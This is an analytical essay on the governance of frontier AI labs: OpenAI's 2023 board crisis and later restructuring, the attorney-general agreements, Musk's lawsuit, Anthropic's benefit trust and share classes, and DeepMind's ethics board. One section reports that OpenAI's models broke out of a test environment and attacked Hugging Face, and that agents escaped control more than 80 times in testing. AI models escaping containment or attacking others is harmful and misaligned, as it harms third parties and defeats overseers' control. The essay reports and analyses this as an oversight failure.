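On Friday 17 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Brockman then resigned from the company. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. More reasons emerged at the trial, including concerns about safety protocols and what directors called a "consistent pattern of lying".

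By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drafting papers for a new company that could hire OpenAI's employees. Nadella testified that he couldn't get a clear answer from the board about why it had acted. He said he wanted to stop employees from founding or joining a rival because their departure would be very bad for both companies.

Over the weekend Altman negotiated with the board about returning. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the directors named their second interim chief executive in three days. Early on Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which was ready to hire their colleagues too. That day employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to Collins-Burke (2025), in *OpenAI's Fault Lines*, about 95 percent of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever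 signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

The signatories also had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of staff shares in doubt. Someone whose shares had been worth $300,000 in early 2023 could hope to get more than $800,000 for them in the sale, which went through in early 2024.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Altman and the board reached a deal for him to return as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft had no vote but helped choose the charity's new directors. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others. He had mostly proposed general business leaders, because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor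 testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. That is legally correct, as is OpenAI's statement that Microsoft never controlled it.

The deal included an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board. One reason to want the full report is that the directors who received the review owed their seats to the deal.

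### Could a better board have won?

On one reading, the structure failed because people and money could leave. The best evidence is Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, because it made the threats to resign far more credible. If she and her colleagues had held out, the researchers might have continued the same work inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. Nadella boasted that year that his company had "the people", "the compute" and "the data", according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see the episode as an example of for-profit rivals' ability to undo a nonprofit's decisions.

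On the other reading, a small board handled a difficult decision badly. It gave 770 worried employees a one-line explanation and had no permanent successor ready, and one of the four directors behind the decision withdrew his support within three days. Nadella called it "amateur city". He was hardly impartial, but WilmerHale made similar criticisms. By contrast, the Novo Nordisk Foundation had a new chair and a slate of directors ready when it replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025.

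A simple calculation shows how the readings are compatible. Suppose the directors valued an OpenAI without Altman but with its staff at 10, Altman's return under a compromise board at 4, and the loss of the staff to Microsoft at 0. Holding out was then worthwhile only if the chance that the staff would stay was above 40 percent. After Microsoft's offer and 730 signatures, few directors would have put it that high. The directors could have raised the chance at the start by gathering evidence they could publish, recruiting a respected successor, and waiting until employees had sold their shares. Talking to Microsoft first might have helped most, but it would have risked warning Altman, who could then have rallied the staff before the vote.

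However well the board had prepared, Microsoft would still have supplied OpenAI's computing power, held rights to its technology, and been able to afford to hire the whole company. By contrast, Novo Nordisk's employees couldn't have taken its factories and patents to a competitor over a weekend. A well-prepared board might have kept Altman out, particularly if most employees had believed its reasons, but it would still have needed Microsoft to stay neutral. The first reading therefore explains more, though the board's mistakes made Microsoft's offer much more effective than it would otherwise have been.

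The employees' motives are harder to judge. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if its signatories hadn't stood to profit from OpenAI's valuation. In its reply to California, OpenAI called a similar accusation outrageous and said there was "zero support" for it. Employees had reason to sign whether they thought the board was wrecking the mission or wanted to sell their shares. Comparing employees who owned many shares with those who owned few might separate the two motives, but 95 percent signed, which leaves little variation to compare. Some may also have signed just because everyone else had.

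The dispute also may not have been about profit at all. Aprill and colleagues argue that the directors seemed increasingly unable to supervise Altman and that, if so, they were doing their duty by dismissing him. A board can't protect a mission if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it. But no public document yet shows Altman choosing money over safety in a decision that the board then tried to reverse. The directors tried to replace a popular chief executive, and they might have done better or worse if they had instead tried to stop the release of a specific dangerous model and shown the staff their evidence.

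An ordinary company's directors might also have lost this dispute. If nearly all of a start-up's engineers threaten to join its largest investor, the board has little bargaining power under any legal form. OpenAI's board was unusual because it could dismiss Altman without first consulting investors. That freedom let the directors act, but it also left them without a major shareholder's support when Microsoft and the staff resisted.

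## How regulators and courts handled OpenAI's restructuring

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. Over the next three years, outsiders tried to hold the company to its purpose. Two state attorneys general negotiated over its restructuring, Musk sued as a former donor, and California sued after OpenAI's models attacked another company. These cases are the best evidence so far of what outside enforcement adds to a nonprofit board.

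### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many, and too vaguely defined, to enforce its purpose themselves. If any of them could sue, a charity might spend its money defending lawsuits from everyone who disagreed with its plans. American states therefore leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in California, so OpenAI had to satisfy both attorneys general.

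A charity's directors can also usually sue on its behalf, and a donor may be able to if the gift came with enforceable conditions. But directors who approve a change are unlikely to challenge it, and most donors attach no such conditions.

### The plan of December 2024 and the retreat

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. OpenAI published its plan that December. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the whole business, while the nonprofit would have hired its own staff and done charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have held shares, but with no more control than any other minority stockholder. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on which of two valuations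 is used, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a critique by legal advocates who opposed the plan.

Not For Private Gain objected that this nonprofit would have had no connection to AI safety, and that the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business. Other objectors petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its May 2025 reply, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with the law and would continue to do so, and that many of the petition's legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly.

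On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still planned to remove the caps on investors' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an interest in claiming credit, but Not For Private Gain, which considers even the final deal a loss for the public, also credits them with most of the improvements. Its comparison of the three structures shows how much OpenAI gave back.

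| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Where the mission outranks profit | Everywhere | Nowhere | Safety and security decisions |
| What the attorneys general oversee | The nonprofit and, through it, the business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and 20 commitments |
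| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | About $30 billion in shares | 26% of the shares, plus a warrant |

Some critics thought that no stake, however large, could solve the problem. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked both officials to reject a proposed $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023 and that the nonprofit's control was only formal.

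OpenAI's nonprofit form gave the public some protection. xAI dropped its benefit status with a single state filing that hardly anyone noticed for a year, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general for more than a year and did not get the structure it first asked for. However, the attorneys general did not preserve OpenAI's old structure.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced similar commitments from the company the next day. In return, neither state's attorney general objected to the restructuring.

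The memorandum leaves the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control through its Class N common stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares are separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still choose the board.

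According to Not For Private Gain, both the Foundation and holders of two thirds of the shares can remove directors, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation holds 26 percent, the others need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach two thirds. If the Foundation sold its stake, they would need only two thirds. Selling would end the Foundation's financial interest in OpenAI's growth but make its chosen directors somewhat easier to remove, though the Foundation could still name their replacements.

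OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or give other shares a vote on appointing directors. These rights protect the Foundation against investors but not against its own board, which may give up the Class N shares whenever it chooses. The Foundation must, however, notify California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days don't start until the notice includes all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the state hires to review it. The notice requirement doesn't give Bonta a veto, and 21 days is short compared with the review of the restructuring by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, which took more than a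 year.

OpenAI accepted a stricter duty on safety than the balancing that PBC law requires. When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security issues, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If a six-month delay for testing would cost $3 billion in sales, they can't count the loss to stockholders against the delay. But a director could still argue that losing the $3 billion would harm the mission, because a less careful rival might get ahead. OpenAI has used much the same reasoning since 2019 to justify raising money, so the rule may restrain a director motivated by profit better than one who sincerely believes that OpenAI must win.

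Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which decisions the rule covers. Bracy notes that the company's charter doesn't define "safety and security". Not For Private Gain regrets that the duty doesn't clearly extend to matters such as lobbying.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces this duty from day to day. OpenAI had to give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, including the development and release of models. The detailed scope of this right depends on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI hasn't published. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, a second Foundation director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

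Other clauses require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year and to make its senior staff available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The company must also provide the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree about how much. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.

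Delaware also expects the company to follow the principles in OpenAI's Charter, which still contains the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, however, the promise isn't legally binding because OpenAI didn't put it in the company's certificate of incorporation.

A San Francisco court hears disputes about the memorandum. Only OpenAI and California's attorney general are parties to it, and they can end it at any time if both agree. Its strength therefore depends on who is attorney general, which can change with each election.

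### What the nonprofit exchanged

OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. In exchange, it received a warrant and a 26 percent stake in ordinary shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the company's valuation of about $500 billion.

The 2023 terms allow a rough comparison between the nonprofit's old claim and its new shares. Outside investors held about $269 billion of the $275 billion in capped claims. If OpenAI eventually pays out V billion dollars, and V is above 275, the nonprofit would have received V − 269 billion under the old terms. Under the new ones it gets 0.26V billion, leaving out the warrant. The shares are therefore worth more than the old claim if total payouts are below about $364 billion, and less if they are above it.

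The last column of the table shows what the nonprofit would have received if every outside investor's cap had grown by 20 percent a year for 15 years and OpenAI had paid out nothing in that time. Microsoft's cap was due to grow at that rate from 2025.

| Total eventually paid out | New terms, without the warrant | Old terms, original caps | Old terms, caps after 15 years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
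| $300 billion | $78 billion | $31 billion | At most $6 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $231 billion | At most $6 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $731 billion | At most $6 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.9 trillion |

So the exchange was bad for the nonprofit if OpenAI earns enormous profits soon, and possibly good if the profits are modest or slow. The caps were meant for enormous profits, when a single company might capture much of the gain from AGI. In the bottom right case, the warrant would have to be worth about $3.3 trillion, a third of the company, to make up the difference. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the full details of the caps, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

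Using a single valuation of $500 billion also understates what the nonprofit gave up. If OpenAI were equally likely to pay out $100 billion or $900 billion, the average would be $500 billion, and the nonprofit's new shares would bring it $130 billion on average. Under the original caps, it would have received almost nothing in the bad case and $631 billion in the good one, or about $316 billion on average. The nonprofit was entitled to whatever was left after other claims were paid, and that kind of claim is worth more when the payout is uncertain, as OpenAI's unusually was.

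OpenAI replies that it needed a structure that could raise capital. That need could justify the exchange even under the original caps. If keeping the caps would have cut the total payout from $500 billion to less than $399 billion, the nonprofit would have ended up with less than the $130 billion it gets from its shares. OpenAI says the nonprofit's directors consulted independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Jennings hired her own adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. The officials may have seen good evidence that the price was fair, but they haven't published it. California also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable for the nonprofit when it gave its consent.

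The new shares also change the Foundation's incentives. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that a warrant that pays out only after tenfold growth will make the Foundation's directors favour speed, even when they decide whether to release a model.

The public hasn't received much of the OpenAI Foundation's money yet. In March 2026, when its stake was worth nearly $200 billion, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). That is about 0.5 percent of the stake, whereas the law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year. A charity can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company, which may explain some of the delay.

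### The first year under the agreement

The two boards still consist of nearly the same people. If Kolter and one other director serve only on the Foundation's board, the other nine of its 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Replacing the company's directors would take a majority of six, so at least four of those nine would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors on both boards know what is happening inside the company, which the 2023 board felt it couldn't count on, but it is hard to see how they could act as a check on themselves.

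Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that graded the agreement's first year, counts him as the second director to serve only the Foundation. It calls the appointment the bare minimum. The appointment did only what the memorandum required, though it came seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI's account of its structure lists Christiano as a Foundation director but still describes the second exclusive seat as a future step.

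*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The claim rests on *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), which reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission summary on the nonprofit's tax returns. The memorandum protects a different text, the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rates OpenAI as compliant on this point. OpenAI's current wording, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", also lacks the old phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. The omissions show what OpenAI now chooses to emphasise, but the omitted words had less legal force than the safety duty it accepted in the same restructuring.

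Two other charges on the site need correcting. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own longer account spreads the closures over roughly two years, so some came before the restructuring. It also says the Foundation must staff the safety committee properly, but the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, so someone at the Foundation has to request it.

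By September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no employee of the OpenAI Foundation who worked on overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at Musk's trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". This division of labour is close to the one in OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024. It would leave part-time directors to supervise one of the world's most complex laboratories with help mainly from the company's own staff.

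The committee has used its power, though. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control affects what OpenAI does. It would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what the delays cost the company, because a week's delay to finish paperwork would show little.

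Directors' other businesses are also a source of dispute. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing court exhibits and press reports, describes a $20 billion contract, made about two months after the memorandum, with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. It also points to OpenAI's talks about buying power from Helion, an energy company in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion, and to its partnership with Sierra, which Taylor runs. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that buy from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

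The site calls some of this self-dealing. A director's stake in a supplier creates a conflict of interest, but doesn't prove that OpenAI overpaid. Cerebras may have offered the best chips available. The important facts are whether directors without a stake approved each deal and what they knew, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked in October 2025 how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

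A stock-market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more. The company filed confidentially for one on 8 June 2026, aiming for a value above $1 trillion, according to the company-data site Sacra. In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing by 2027, and in September Altman ruled out 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition has written to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, asking it to make OpenAI explain its governance to investors in full. In the letter, the coalition appeals to investors' fear that the Foundation might put the mission ahead of the share price, though most of its members presumably hope the Foundation will do so.

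### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had improperly turned a charity into a for-profit business and enriched themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars from the defendants, who included Microsoft, as well as Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

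The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, used an advisory jury, whose verdict doesn't bind the court. On 18 May 2026 the jurors found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the case, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit Gets Tossed In Under 2 Hours*. She considered the finding well supported by the evidence.

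The jurors decided only whether Musk had sued in time, so no court has decided whether his gifts bound OpenAI to a particular purpose, whether its leaders betrayed that purpose, or whether they enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if that court found that he had sued in time, he would still have to prove the rest of his case.

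Time limits on lawsuits are poorly suited to gradual drift. A donor who sued in 2019 could have pointed to little harm, and OpenAI could have answered that the caps on investor returns protected its mission. By the time the harm looked serious, the donor might have known the basic facts for years. Time limits are useful because investors and employees need to know that a structure is safe from challenge before they commit to it. But they require a private plaintiff to recognise drift early, while it still looks like an ordinary change of strategy.

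### California goes to court

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to stop, according to Not For Private Gain. The safety committee's remit covers decisions about how to test models, but OpenAI hasn't revealed whether the committee knew of the warning signs. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

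Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November it sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group, accusing them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

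OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court hasn't yet ruled on the allegations.

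In the memorandum, OpenAI promised California timely information about its operations. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, the attorney general learned much less from regular meetings with the company than the memorandum seemed to promise, and he needed the powers of a court to learn more.

The suit accused OpenAI of endangering the public and named the Foundation, which was supposed to prevent this, as a defendant. California based the suit on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to ordinary companies too, so Bonta could have sued OpenAI even if it had never been a charity. OpenAI's nonprofit status had instead given the state its bargaining power over the restructuring, when OpenAI wanted something from the attorneys general.

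The state also had reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The memorandum's opening pages emphasize jobs and tax revenue, and its first clause keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this dependence, but only after an attack that had made headlines around the world.

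## Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's failed bid for independence

OpenAI had to bargain with two attorneys general because a charity controlled it. No charity has controlled Anthropic or DeepMind, so any protection for their missions has to come from contracts, share classes and the people who hold the shares. Anthropic's founders wrote protections into the company's documents while it was still small. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and spent much of the next seven years asking for more independence.

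### The trust as its designers planned it

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In 2021 they wrote their first safeguard, a Long-Term Benefit Committee, into Anthropic's investment documents. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It then replaced the committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

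Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's design as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. It reasoned that a young company works best when it has few people to consult, and that outsiders need more protection as its products become more powerful.

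Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; and three leaders of charities. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they elect a successor. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has joined the trust.

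Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may suit its main power, choosing directors, but the trustees would depend more on others when judging whether a model is dangerous. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

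The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid effort far out of proportion to the benefit. It must also notify the trustees before taking certain actions that could materially affect its business or organisation.

The company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trustees may have to oppose these stockholders' interests. If the trustees neglected the public, the public would have to rely on an investor to sue on its behalf.

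The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust. Trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors, because otherwise the trustees could have installed a friendly board and rewritten the rules with it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

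### Doubts about the trust's power

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. His answer presumably reassured investors, but it was less clearly reassuring for anyone who hoped the trustees could overrule a determined chief executive.

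*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would see at once that the trust had no real power. The trust has to be able to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and even without bad faith, a lawyer could easily draft an agreement that failed to give it that ability.

In their 2023 accounts of the trust, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large a supermajority of stockholder votes was needed to abolish it. If the threshold were 75 percent, stockholders who wanted to keep the trust would need just over 25 percent of the votes to save it, and at 90 percent they would need just over 10 percent. Without knowing the threshold and who held the votes, outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large investors could abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) called the supermajority provision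 a "kill switch" in an article about a paper comparing Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but concluded that neither company had resolved the tension between profit and mission.

Anthropic's case for the trust starts from the law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. The trust makes most directors answer to trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Trustees may therefore influence directors without removing any of them, since a director who wants to keep her seat has a reason to listen.

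The trust has at least used its power to appoint directors. It put Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, on the board in 2024. On 14 April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority, according to Kingston, a business ethicist. That was well within the promised four years. But the trust's power remains largely untested, because the founders may have welcomed both appointments and the trust hasn't publicly removed a director or overruled management.

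### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rebuilt the structure before its listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Right to money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
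| T | The trust | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders own | None | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of other directors |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic's listing on 19 November was the largest on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Investors bought 980 million Class A shares but can't outvote the founders. Alphabet owns nearly 10 percent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If either company sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain votes.

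Founder LLC's single Class F share always has 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei can't decide alone. Benjamin Mann, whom many people call a co-founder, isn't a member of the LLC.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. A founder who abstains in a close dispute could therefore let public shareholders decide the outcome. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each about 1.6 percent of the vote, Financial Express reports. If all seven agree, they have about 61 percent of the total vote.

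If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, ending the founders' control. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, making a quick takeover harder.

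*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stake would be worth roughly $75 billion at the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The trustees have no share in Anthropic's profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and owns 26 percent of the company. Anthropic's trustees therefore have less reason than the foundation to want a higher share price, even to fund charity.

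### Who fills the seven seats

Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and stockholders the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press report, states that the trust controls three seats outright. The trust also nominates a seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person.

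The two counts are compatible if the trust has four Class T seats and needs consent for one of them. The registration statement is consistent with this because it gives the trust authority over the Class T directors only "generally". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, also calls one of the four seats "trickier". The consent rule therefore probably exists, but the evidence for its details is second-hand.

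Under the stock exchange's rules, Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust can choose most of its board, so it needn't have an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which can limit the trust's power over the board.

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would eventually have elected three of five directors, or 60 percent. If the consent rule works as described, the trust now freely chooses three of seven, or 43 percent. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, such as preventing a handful of trustees from taking control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but it still weakened a commitment that outsiders could check.

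### A disputed release

If the trustees wanted to stop the release of a powerful model and all seven founders wanted to go ahead, the trustees would have to find out about the release in time. They can ask for test results, but it isn't clear that a release is among the actions Anthropic must tell them about in advance.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop, because the trust neither runs the company nor sets its strategy. They also can't dismiss Dario Amodei. They would have to persuade at least four of the seven directors to vote for a halt. A board normally has authority over management and could replace a chief executive who ignored it, although Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus about who decides on a release.

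If one of the three directors whom the trust freely chooses sided with the founders, the trustees could replace her. They would need the committee's consent to replace the director in the seventh seat. If the committee also needs the trust's agreement, an independent-minded director in that seat might be hard for either side to remove.

An example with invented odds shows how much the seventh seat matters. Suppose the three stockholder-elected directors support the release, each of the trust's three directors has a 90 percent chance of opposing it, and the seventh director has a 50 percent chance. If they decide independently, the board has about a 36 percent chance of stopping the release. If the trustees replace any of their three directors who support the release, that chance rises to 50 percent. If they could also replace the seventh director, they could eventually be almost certain of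 stopping it.

Four of the founders can direct the Class F share to elect different people to the three stockholder seats, but not to the trust's seats. To go further, they would need to change the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure is very difficult because several parties must substantially agree. An override therefore seems possible but unlikely to be quick.

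Employees would take part through their Class E shares, with voting power that depends almost entirely on how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. The rule favours people who have given up some personal gain, which should weaken the financial motive that made the 2023 OpenAI staff letter hard to interpret. But these employees may still want their chosen charities to receive more money, and they may also trust the founders.

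The founders manage the company, so they can act faster than the trustees. They could release the model while the trustees were still looking for a new director. The board could withdraw it later, since Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, but by then someone might have misused it. The trustees' best protection is to choose directors who will ask for the evidence well before a release.

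The founders might be acting from conviction rather than greed. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that some Silicon Valley leaders truly believe their work benefits humanity and may not ask how to measure that benefit. If Anthropic's founders thought a careful laboratory had to stay ahead of careless ones, they could defend the release as part of the mission. The trustees would then need to win an argument about risk, and a rule against self-enrichment wouldn't help them.

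### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The journalist Parmy Olson writes in *Supremacy* (2024) that Facebook was also interested but wouldn't accept the founders' demand for an ethics board. Google agreed to the board and to a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology.

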